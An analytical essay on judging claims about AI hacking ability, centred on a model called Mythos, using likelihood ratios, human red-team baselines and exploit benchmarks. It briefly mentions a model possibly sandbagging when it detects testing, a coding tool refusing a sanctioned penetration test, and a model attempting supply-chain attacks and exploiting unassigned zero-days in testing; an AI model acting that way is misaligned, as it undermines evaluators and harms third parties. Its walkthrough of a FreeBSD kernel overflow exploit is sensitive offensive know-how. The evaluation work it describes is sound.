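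*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports tests by AISLE, which builds a competing system for finding flaws. AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the code that contained Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, and another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD bug. But AISLE had isolated the relevant code beforehand, which made the task much easier, so the tests don't show whether the models could have found the flaws among millions of lines.

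GPT-5.5 is a better example of a rival. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. That difference is too small to rank them. No model before Mythos had completed the attack. Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to catch up, but AISI published GPT-5.5's result just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

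The open-weight models were further behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both older and weaker than Mythos Preview. So in June, the closest substitute for Mythos was another closed model, whose developer could still refuse or monitor its users.

How well other models perform affects both how much of a test result to credit to Mythos and how much an attacker would gain from using Mythos in particular. If an older model would have found the same flaws in the classified systems, the agencies learned more about their networks than about Mythos. The skill is no safer when other models have it too. The signers say AI is greatly reducing the difficulty of finding flaws and writing exploits, and if many models can do this, more people can misuse it and restricting one model will achieve less.

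### The argument that recent models are on trend

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the newest models continued a long trend and were not a sudden jump. The Forum is funded by industry, and its six members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

His numerical evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection. But scores can't exceed 100%, so improvements near the top look small. Mythos failed 7% of the problems, compared with about 20% for the leading models of early 2026, a reduction of almost two-thirds. The test also covers ordinary programming,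 not hacking.

Meserole then lists flaws that AI systems had found in real software. One system found a single flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with other models in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep found about 20 that summer. These examples show that AI was finding real flaws well before Mythos. They are less convincing as evidence of a smooth trend towards the thousands Anthropic reported in April 2026. Some of that increase must come from how much each group spent on searching, so the counts can't show whether the models themselves suddenly became much more capable.

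Direct measures of hacking skill count against this argument. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Epoch found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Both models also exceeded the trend in AISI's time-horizon measurements, though AISI could not yet tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

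If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a model exactly on the old trend would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026. Keeping Mythos from attackers could therefore give defenders some extra months, provided no other developer matched it sooner, but GPT-5.5 had nearly done so by the end of April. Meserole considers the danger predictable but still serious. He told the subcommittee that state-linked hackers and unskilled criminals were already using AI models in attacks, and that poorly funded water systems, hospitals and local governments were especially exposed.

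## How much a successful break-in proves without a comparison

A break-in is good evidence that an attacker is unusually skilled only if a less skilled attacker would probably have failed. If a hospital's administrator password is "password", an expert and a novice will both get in, so the break-in doesn't show how skilled either of them is. Before treating a model's success as a sign of exceptional ability, a reader needs a baseline, which is the result that human testers, older tools or earlier models get on the same task.

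### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a person who thinks a model is as likely as not to be highly capable holds odds of 1 to 1. A result with a ratio of 4 should move them to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A result with a ratio of 1 should not change their odds.

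In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. Its result on a given model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. Kaur concludes that a red-team test's value depends on how well it distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, and that the success rate alone is the wrong number to report.

Kaur writes mainly about attempts to make a model produce harmful output, and about how much a clean result proves. This section extends the idea to break-ins, where the model is the attacker. The arithmetic is the same, but the two rates are now the chance that a highly capable model gets into a system and the chance that an ordinary one does.

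### An illustration with ten systems

Suppose a model breaks into nine of ten systems. The probabilities that follow are purely illustrative. Let a highly capable model get into each system with probability 0.9, and an ordinary one with probability 0.7. Each success favours the "highly capable" hypothesis by 0.9/0.7, and the one failure counts against it by 0.1/0.3. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9/0.7)^9 × (0.1/0.3) ≈ 3.2

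which is weak evidence. If an ordinary model would get into each system with a probability of only 0.2, the ratio is

(0.9/0.2)^9 × (0.1/0.8) ≈ 95,000

which is overwhelming.

| Ordinary model's chance of getting into each system | Likelihood ratio for nine successes in ten | Probability that the model is highly capable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 98% |
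| 0.2 | 95,000 | over 99.99% |

The model succeeded nine times in every row, so a news story that reports only those successes leaves out the most important number, the comparison figure.

These figures assume that each break-in is independent of the others, which is rarely true in real networks because their systems share software, passwords and administrators. In 2023 a CISA red team cracked one account's weak password at a federal agency and used the account to move through much of one part of the network, because the servers there had mostly the same accounts and permissions. Counting each server as a separate success would have exaggerated the team's skill.

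Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample. Let ρ measure how strongly the results on different systems go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then n systems are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kaur uses the same correction for test prompts that are variations on a few templates, and warns that it is approximate. With ten systems and a ρ of 0.5, the sample shrinks to 1.8 systems. Shrinking the exponents in proportion brings the ratio of 95,000 down to about 8, and the ratio of 3.2 down to about 1.2.

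### What human red teams achieve

The public record suggests that people usually succeed at such tests, so Warner's claim about "almost all" of the classified systems would probably not be surprising even if it were literally true.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly all the major weapon systems the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could jeopardise their missions. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet that nobody had changed. One team took control through flaws that an earlier assessment had reported, because the programme had corrected only 1 of 20. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers,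 though not people with physical access.

Officials in charge of some of these weapons complained that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Sceptics make the same complaint about Mythos. This matters less when the model is compared with a human team that had similar help.

More recent results are somewhat better. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judges whether military systems would survive attacks of all kinds, including physical ones. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 6 of 12 systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. The shortfalls in 2025 came mainly from cyber weaknesses. In its 2023 assessments, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions.

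Human teams have also done well against civilian networks. In 2023, CISA tested a federal agency's network without warning its defenders. The CISA team got in through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw, and separately by phishing an employee. It then found a file of passwords left by a former employee, gained full control of the agency's Windows network, and went unnoticed throughout this phase. CISA (2024) describes another test in which its team reached a dashboard for industrial equipment at a critical infrastructure operator.

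Agencies may prefer to publish their more dramatic cases, but the totals from GAO and DOT&E support the same conclusion. If the classified systems resembled these targets, a good human team would probably have got into most of them, and 0.7 would be a better guess than 0.2 for the ordinary attacker's chance of success. The result would then be only weak evidence that Mythos is better than such a team. A model that only matches professionals could still be dangerous if people without their skills used it.

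The classified systems could also be much harder targets than a half-finished weapon or a neglected web server. The NSA's red team may already have the results that would settle this.

### People and AI agents on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) is an example of a proper comparison. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave AI agents the same task, starting from the same kind of virtual machine. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each agent's run.

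An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and divides up the work. The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends sub-agents to attack several targets at once and a separate module checks what they report. They also tried existing scaffolds, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a research system called CyAgent. They scored findings for technical difficulty and severity, and gave less credit for flaws that an attacker had confirmed but not exploited.

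| Attacker | Rank among the 15 with any findings | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

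All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator-level or similar access. A break-in at the university by an AI would therefore have been almost no evidence of unusual ability. The difficulty and severity of the findings distinguished the attackers much better. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second on severity and third on difficulty, so its high rank does not depend much on how the researchers weighted the two.

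The agents raised more false alarms than the people did. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings, while 18% of the findings from the mixed-model ARTEMIS and 45% from the GPT-5 version were invalid. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the site had sent it back to the login page. Anyone who counts a model's findings before a person has checked them will overrate the model.

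The paper's abstract compares $60 an hour for a professional with $18 for ARTEMIS. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so these results don't yet show that an agent can be both cheap and excellent.

In Lin and colleagues' test at a university, GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh or last depending on its scaffold, so comparisons between models are hard to interpret if each uses a different scaffold. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) avoids this problem by using a fixed scaffold to test models on six flaws linked to Mythos. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the ten professionals in their study are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked, which limits what the study can show about real attacks.

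### Comparing Mythos with other models

The agents in the university study ran on models from 2025, so the more useful published comparisons for Mythos are with its rivals. *ExploitBench* (2026) gives models known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far each model gets towards controlling the program. With three attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 flaws. No other model in the test, including GPT-5.5, reached that level on any flaw.

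An ordinary model has almost no chance of succeeding on this test, so each success is strong evidence that Mythos is unusual. Higher spending may explain part of the gap, since Mythos Preview cost about $200 per attempt and the cheapest model cost less than $1. By contrast, the 32-step simulated company attack barely distinguishes Mythos from GPT-5.5, which completed it almost as often.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and that evaluations by the US government and academic researchers put Mythos well ahead of the strongest public models. So Mythos Preview was very probably unusually capable when it appeared, but the good evidence for this comes from controlled comparisons, and the classified test adds little to it.

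Developers can build a baseline into how they report results. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a "Limited" cyber rating means that a model adds no material threat beyond that of similar open-weight models. Testers found the Beam model roughly level with those models. But a model could keep a "Limited" rating while it and similar open-weight models became more dangerous together.

### "Hours, not weeks"

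A speed claim such as "hours, not weeks" is informative only when compared with the time human testers needed on the same systems with the same access. Taking only hours is not remarkable in itself, since the two-person team that GAO described took one hour to get in, and the professionals at the university all found a critical flaw within ten hours of active work.

Suppose a human team takes three weeks to break into a network. It spends the first week waiting for accounts and the second learning how the network is laid out, then gets in during the third. Testers then give Mythos the accounts and the team's notes, and Mythos gets in after five hours. Those five hours should be compared with the team's third week alone. If Mythos had taken five hours without the accounts or notes, the result would be far more impressive.

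A figure of "weeks" for a human team may also be the time scheduled for the test, not the time the team needed to break in. Lin and colleagues note that most professional tests last one or two weeks, and a team that gets in on the first day may spend the rest of the test looking for other flaws. CISA's team spent about five months on the undetected phase of its 2023 test, but it was imitating patient state hackers, so the five months are weak evidence of how fast it could have worked.

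Even careful researchers struggle to start timing every participant at the same point. The top-ranked professional at the university, for example, had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine. Elapsed time is also hard to compare because ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so one hour could include several hours of work. Defenders care about elapsed time, but measuring skill also requires knowing the total work and its cost.

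Claims about defensive speed have the same weakness. Hugging Face said that AI had cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack on its systems from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement is available for people working at their own pace.

One Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break in is not a useful measure of a system's security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying. This is a good reason not to call a system safe just because it withstood a week of attacks. Speed still matters when judging a model, since a faster attacker can try more targets.

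### What a failure to break in shows

A failure is evidence that a model is weak only if a capable model would probably have succeeded in the same test. The likelihood ratio for a failure is the capable model's chance of failing divided by the ordinary model's chance of failing. If the capable model has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and the ordinary model has a 0.1 chance, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is fairly strong evidence against high capability.

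Suppose the testers make so little effort that a capable model would break in only 5% of the time and an ordinary one 1%. A capable model is then 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, times as likely to fail as an ordinary one. Ten independent failures lower that ratio only to 0.66, which should barely change anyone's mind about whether the model is capable.

Kaur makes a similar comparison for harmful outputs. Suppose a red-team campaign would get a harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful output from an unsafe model and a 1 in 2,000 chance from a safe one. Kaur also warns that if an expert tries a hundred things in a campaign, they count as one trial rather than a hundred, because the expert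 chooses each in light of the last.

The university study includes several failures that had little to do with hacking skill. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused the task, yet the same Claude model ran the sub-agents in the version of ARTEMIS that came second. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because it struggled to use a graphical interface. None of the professionals got into an old server because their browsers rejected its encryption, while both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

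The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found all four at least once, though often only with fairly specific hints. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out the attack. A tester who saw only the original failures could easily have decided that it couldn't carry out the attacks.

Testers can check their own effort with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability being tested. If the control gets in nine times out of ten and the new model never does, the new model's failure is evidence that it lacks the ability. If the control also fails, the test was too weak. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. A control can still mislead if the new model detects that it is being tested and deliberately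 underperforms.

A few failed attempts also don't rule out a substantial chance of later success, and an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. By the standard formula that Kaur uses, a model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Weak effort by human testers has the opposite effect, making the model look better than it is. GAO describes one team that had only 41 hours with a system and another that was not allowed to attack the contractor's network its target relied on. DOT&E's 2019 *Cyber Assessments* warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the state hackers they imitate, and its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* still reported shortages of staff and resources in 2022. If Mythos got into a classified system that a human team had failed to breach, the NSA would need to check how much time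 and freedom that team had before crediting the difference to the model.

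## Whether a model that finds flaws can also exploit them

The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. How much that distinction matters depends on the flaw. Anyone who notices that the hospital site doesn't check who owns a results page can start copying records within minutes. Memory-corruption bugs, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory, usually take much more work to exploit. Most published tests of exploit-building use these bugs.

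### From flaw to exploit in FreeBSD

The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in April is a memory-corruption bug, which AISLE describes in detail. FreeBSD's file-sharing service rebuilds part of each incoming message in a 128-byte buffer, a fixed block of memory. A header takes up about the first 32 bytes. The service then copies in a credential of up to 400 bytes from the message without checking that it fits in the remaining space. To find the flaw, a model has to notice that this check is missing.

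The next step is to confirm that the flaw is real, since other code might already reject long credentials. A tester can send an oversized credential to a test machine to see whether it crashes, then repeat the attempt on a patched copy, which should keep running. Security researchers use the term "proof of concept" for an input that triggers a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reproduce or reach the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

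An attacker also has to reach the flaw from outside. This is easy with the FreeBSD flaw, because the credential and its stated length arrive in a network message that the attacker writes. In other programs, the faulty line may run only with values that an attacker can't set.

The 300 or so extra bytes overwrite the return address, which determines what code the processor runs next, so an attacker can use them to take control. Two common protections make this difficult. A stack canary is a secret value stored in front of the return address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Address randomisation loads code at an unpredictable place in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to send the processor. Neither protected FreeBSD here, because the compiler added canaries only to certain kinds of buffer, which didn't include this one, and the kernel always loaded at the same address.

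Finally, the attacker has to run code. The full set of instructions needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow had room for only about 304. Mythos Preview spread the work over 15 messages, each of which wrote 32 bytes into the kernel's memory. AISLE, which is generally sceptical about Mythos, calls this the "genuinely creative step". The finished exploit saved the attacker's login key to the disk, which gave the attacker full control of the machine.

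### Where most flaws drop out

Many reported flaws are real bugs that are of little or no use to an attacker. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. Stenberg, who leads curl's development, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the reports described real problems, but his team accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg did not know which model the service used.

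With serious flaws, models tend to fail later, after causing a crash but before building a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel, and *ExploitBench* did the same for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. With the patches, the models had little work to do to find the flaws.

| Target | Model | Flaws supplied | Flaws triggered | Flaws fully exploited |
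|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox engine | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows kernel | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| V8 (ExploitBench) | Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 |
| V8 (ExploitBench) | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| V8 (ExploitBench) | Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 triggered nearly as many of the Windows flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited none of them. A model's record at finding or triggering flaws is therefore a poor guide to whether it can exploit them.

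In the V8 results, the hardest step was escaping the sandbox. V8 keeps a web page's objects in this walled-off area of memory so that a bug there doesn't expose the rest of the program. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox with 35 flaws but escaped with only 21. For GPT-5.5 the count fell from 13 to 2, and for Opus 4.7 from 12 to none. Once Mythos Preview had escaped, it usually completed the exploit.

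Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The model can therefore sometimes exploit a flaw within hours, at least when it starts with the patch.

### What ExploitBench and ExploitGym count as success

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark than ExploitBench, but their scores are hard to compare because the test conditions differ.

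| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 41 in V8 | 898, of which 185 are in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel and 520 in other programs |
| What the model receives | A description, the patch, and vulnerable and fixed versions | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch |
| Limits in the main test | 300 turns, three attempts | Two hours, one attempt |
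| Protections | On | Off, then on for a second run of the solved tasks |
| Full success | Running code of the attacker's choice | Retrieving a secret that requires such code, by way of the intended flaw |

ExploitBench divides the path to an exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. To test the last one, the grading program picks a random name, and the exploit has to make the operating system give that name to V8's main thread, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The exploit must work in three rounds with memory arranged differently each time, so a lucky guess at an address won't pass. Even complete success doesn't give an attacker control of the computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab.

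GPT-5.5 reached the top level on one flaw when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool, but Mythos Preview's lead is still large. One of Mythos Preview's exploits worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. This reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one attempt. The exploit surprised Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

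With ordinary protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with the protections on, most of the exploits were stopped, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21.

A model can turn an unpromising bug into a working exploit. In one example, GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that caused only a harmless error in the release version of V8, so someone who had seen only the script could easily have dismissed the bug. GPT-5.4 found a variant that read past the end of an object, developed this into a way to read any memory in the program, and then ran the command that revealed the secret. With the protections on, it could no longer run its code.

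ExploitGym's rule that a model must use the intended flaw also affects the ranking. If every route to the secret counts, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, which nearly closes the gap. The rule makes sense for measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is, but an attacker would use any flaw that worked.

Newer models have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 30.3%, and Anthropic's Mythos version of Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws let an attacker run code, even with protections off, so Astra may have exploited about two thirds of those that allow it. OpenAI lifted the time limit for its own models, so comparisons with the two-hour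 results from May are unreliable.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* qualifies the 100% score by noting that it combines five attempts per flaw and that the model may have seen some of these old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on them, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 11.5% for Sol with fewer limits. Memorisation may explain part of Astra's lower score, but the new test also gives no credit for partial progress, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit.

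During that test Astra also found and exploited two zero-days that nobody had given it. This is better evidence of danger than either benchmark score, because Astra did both itself. However, it solved none of the hardest tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used current software with no planted flaws.

### Whether Mythos was a leap in finding flaws

In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI assessed finding and exploiting flaws as separate skills and reached different conclusions about them. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, mainly in exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval for GPT-5.5 is 1 to 5 months. Epoch thinks people disagreed about the two models partly because some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger.

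Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. It therefore counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the count to keep rising because public records lag behind discovery.

However, Mythos arrived with a lot of money for searching, including up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic. Suppose a company spent $10,000 a month on an older model in 2025 and found ten serious flaws each month. In May 2026 it receives Mythos and $100,000 in credits, and finds 36. Mythos may be much better at finding flaws, or the older model might also have found 36 with ten times the budget. The company can't tell which from the count alone, but it could find out by running both models on the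 same code with the same budget.

Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Fewer false alarms are plausible because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. Mythos Preview may also judge severity better than earlier models, though outside reviewers still disagreed with many of its high and critical ratings.

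### The curl scan

The best-known evidence against a leap in vulnerability discovery comes from curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos ran for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counts three, which described limitations that curl already documented, and classes the fourth as an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but added that the model might do better on other code.

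Curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, so many of the easier flaws were already gone when Mythos searched the code. A project that had never used such tools could expect a much longer list of findings, as Stenberg himself says.

Mythos's May scan of curl clearly missed a lot, although Epoch suggests that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos could have found. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them credited to AISLE. By early October, Stenberg was preparing fixes for 22 more, including one of high severity (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). But many researchers searched curl after Stenberg's post, and one scan can't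 show what Mythos would have found with the same effort. The case is good evidence that Mythos doesn't find everything in a single pass, but it is little evidence of whether Mythos can exploit flaws, because the scan did not test exploitation.

### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

AISLE isolated the faulty FreeBSD function before showing it to small, cheap models, whereas Mythos Preview had to choose where to look. This is the main objection to AISLE's finding that the small models could recognise the flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the small models' task to finding one beside two pieces of straw.

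The small models were also poor at recognising safe code. AISLE later gave six of them the original function and the patched one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version. A report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw existed, so it is very weak evidence of a flaw. At that false alarm rate, a model checking a program with one faulty function among 1,000 would produce about 670 reports, and only one would be right. The false alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, since a patched function looks more suspicious than most code.

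AISLE responded with a second test, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. It used a simple scanner in which a cheap model reads every file, lists possible flaws and reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole 1,653-line file, five of six models reported the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs. On the patched file, the models wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs. Fort then had the smallest OpenAI model scan FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and his team examined the top 30 to 40. Some were real bugs, including at least one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model usage.

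This second test largely resolves the objection about isolated code, though Fort doesn't say how many of the hundreds of findings were false. Cheap models can find real flaws in a large program if someone has the resources to sort through the results.

AISLE has much less evidence on exploitation. When it told the small models that the FreeBSD overflow had room for only 304 bytes, several proposed plausible ways around the limit, but none proposed sending a series of messages, as Mythos Preview had. AISLE did not run any of the proposals, and the models had no tools to test them. AISLE itself says this kind of engineering sets Mythos Preview apart.

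### What "found vulnerabilities within hours" implies

By itself, the official's statement means that Mythos, possibly with a lot of help, quickly found weaknesses the official considered real. Whether anyone could have exploited them depends heavily on their type and number.

If the flaws a model found were memory-corruption bugs in well-protected software, it probably could not have exploited most of them. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited only 45 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, or 5%, even though it was given an input that triggered each one. A long list of flaws would still be worrying. If each had an independent 5% chance of yielding an exploit, 60 flaws would give a 95% chance of at least one.

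If the flaws were default passwords, missing permission checks or servers lacking patches that had long been available, an intruder could have used them almost as soon as they were found. Human red teams have often got into military systems through such flaws. In that case the official's statement would be accurate, and Warner's "broke into" could be too. The agencies could help show whether the flaws were of this kind by publishing a count by type, without naming any system.

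## Whether success in a test carries over to defended networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine. To steal a hospital's patient database, the attacker then has to find passwords and move between computers for hours or days without being stopped. Researchers test whether models can do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges, but most of these have no defenders. A model that succeeds there may fail against a hospital whose staff and software watch for intruders.

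### AISI's first two cyber ranges

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether a model can also carry out dozens of steps in sequence.

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or partly separated sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move between sections and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

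| Model | Full attacks on The Last Ones | Full attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 (about 22 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports the later version's results. The difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance with only ten attempts each, so the Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the later version had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10, which makes no practical difference.

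An average of 22 steps is about two-thirds of the attack's steps but a smaller share of the work, because the later steps take longer. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that an earlier model's best run also reached 22 steps. The researchers estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so these times are rough.

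In their early failures on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the industrial equipment. These failures are therefore almost no evidence of how well the models could attack the equipment itself.

### The effect of more computing

AISI found that a model's progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. A line through those two points is

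steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(T/10)

where T is the number of tokens in millions. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens and would need about 38 billion to finish the attack. That is 380 times AISI's limit, and the line may well not hold that far because the last steps are harder.

Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million tokens, so a better model can do what an older one would need a much larger token budget to do. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 steps for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

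Spending more is the easiest way for an attacker to improve the odds of success, since letting a model run for longer takes no technical skill. A model that fails within a tester's budget might therefore succeed for a state with a larger budget, provided nobody interrupts it.

### What the ranges left out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, no detection software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model could try one stolen password on 200 computers without consequence. On a real hospital network, detection software might flag the attempts within a minute, and someone could lock the account.

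AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

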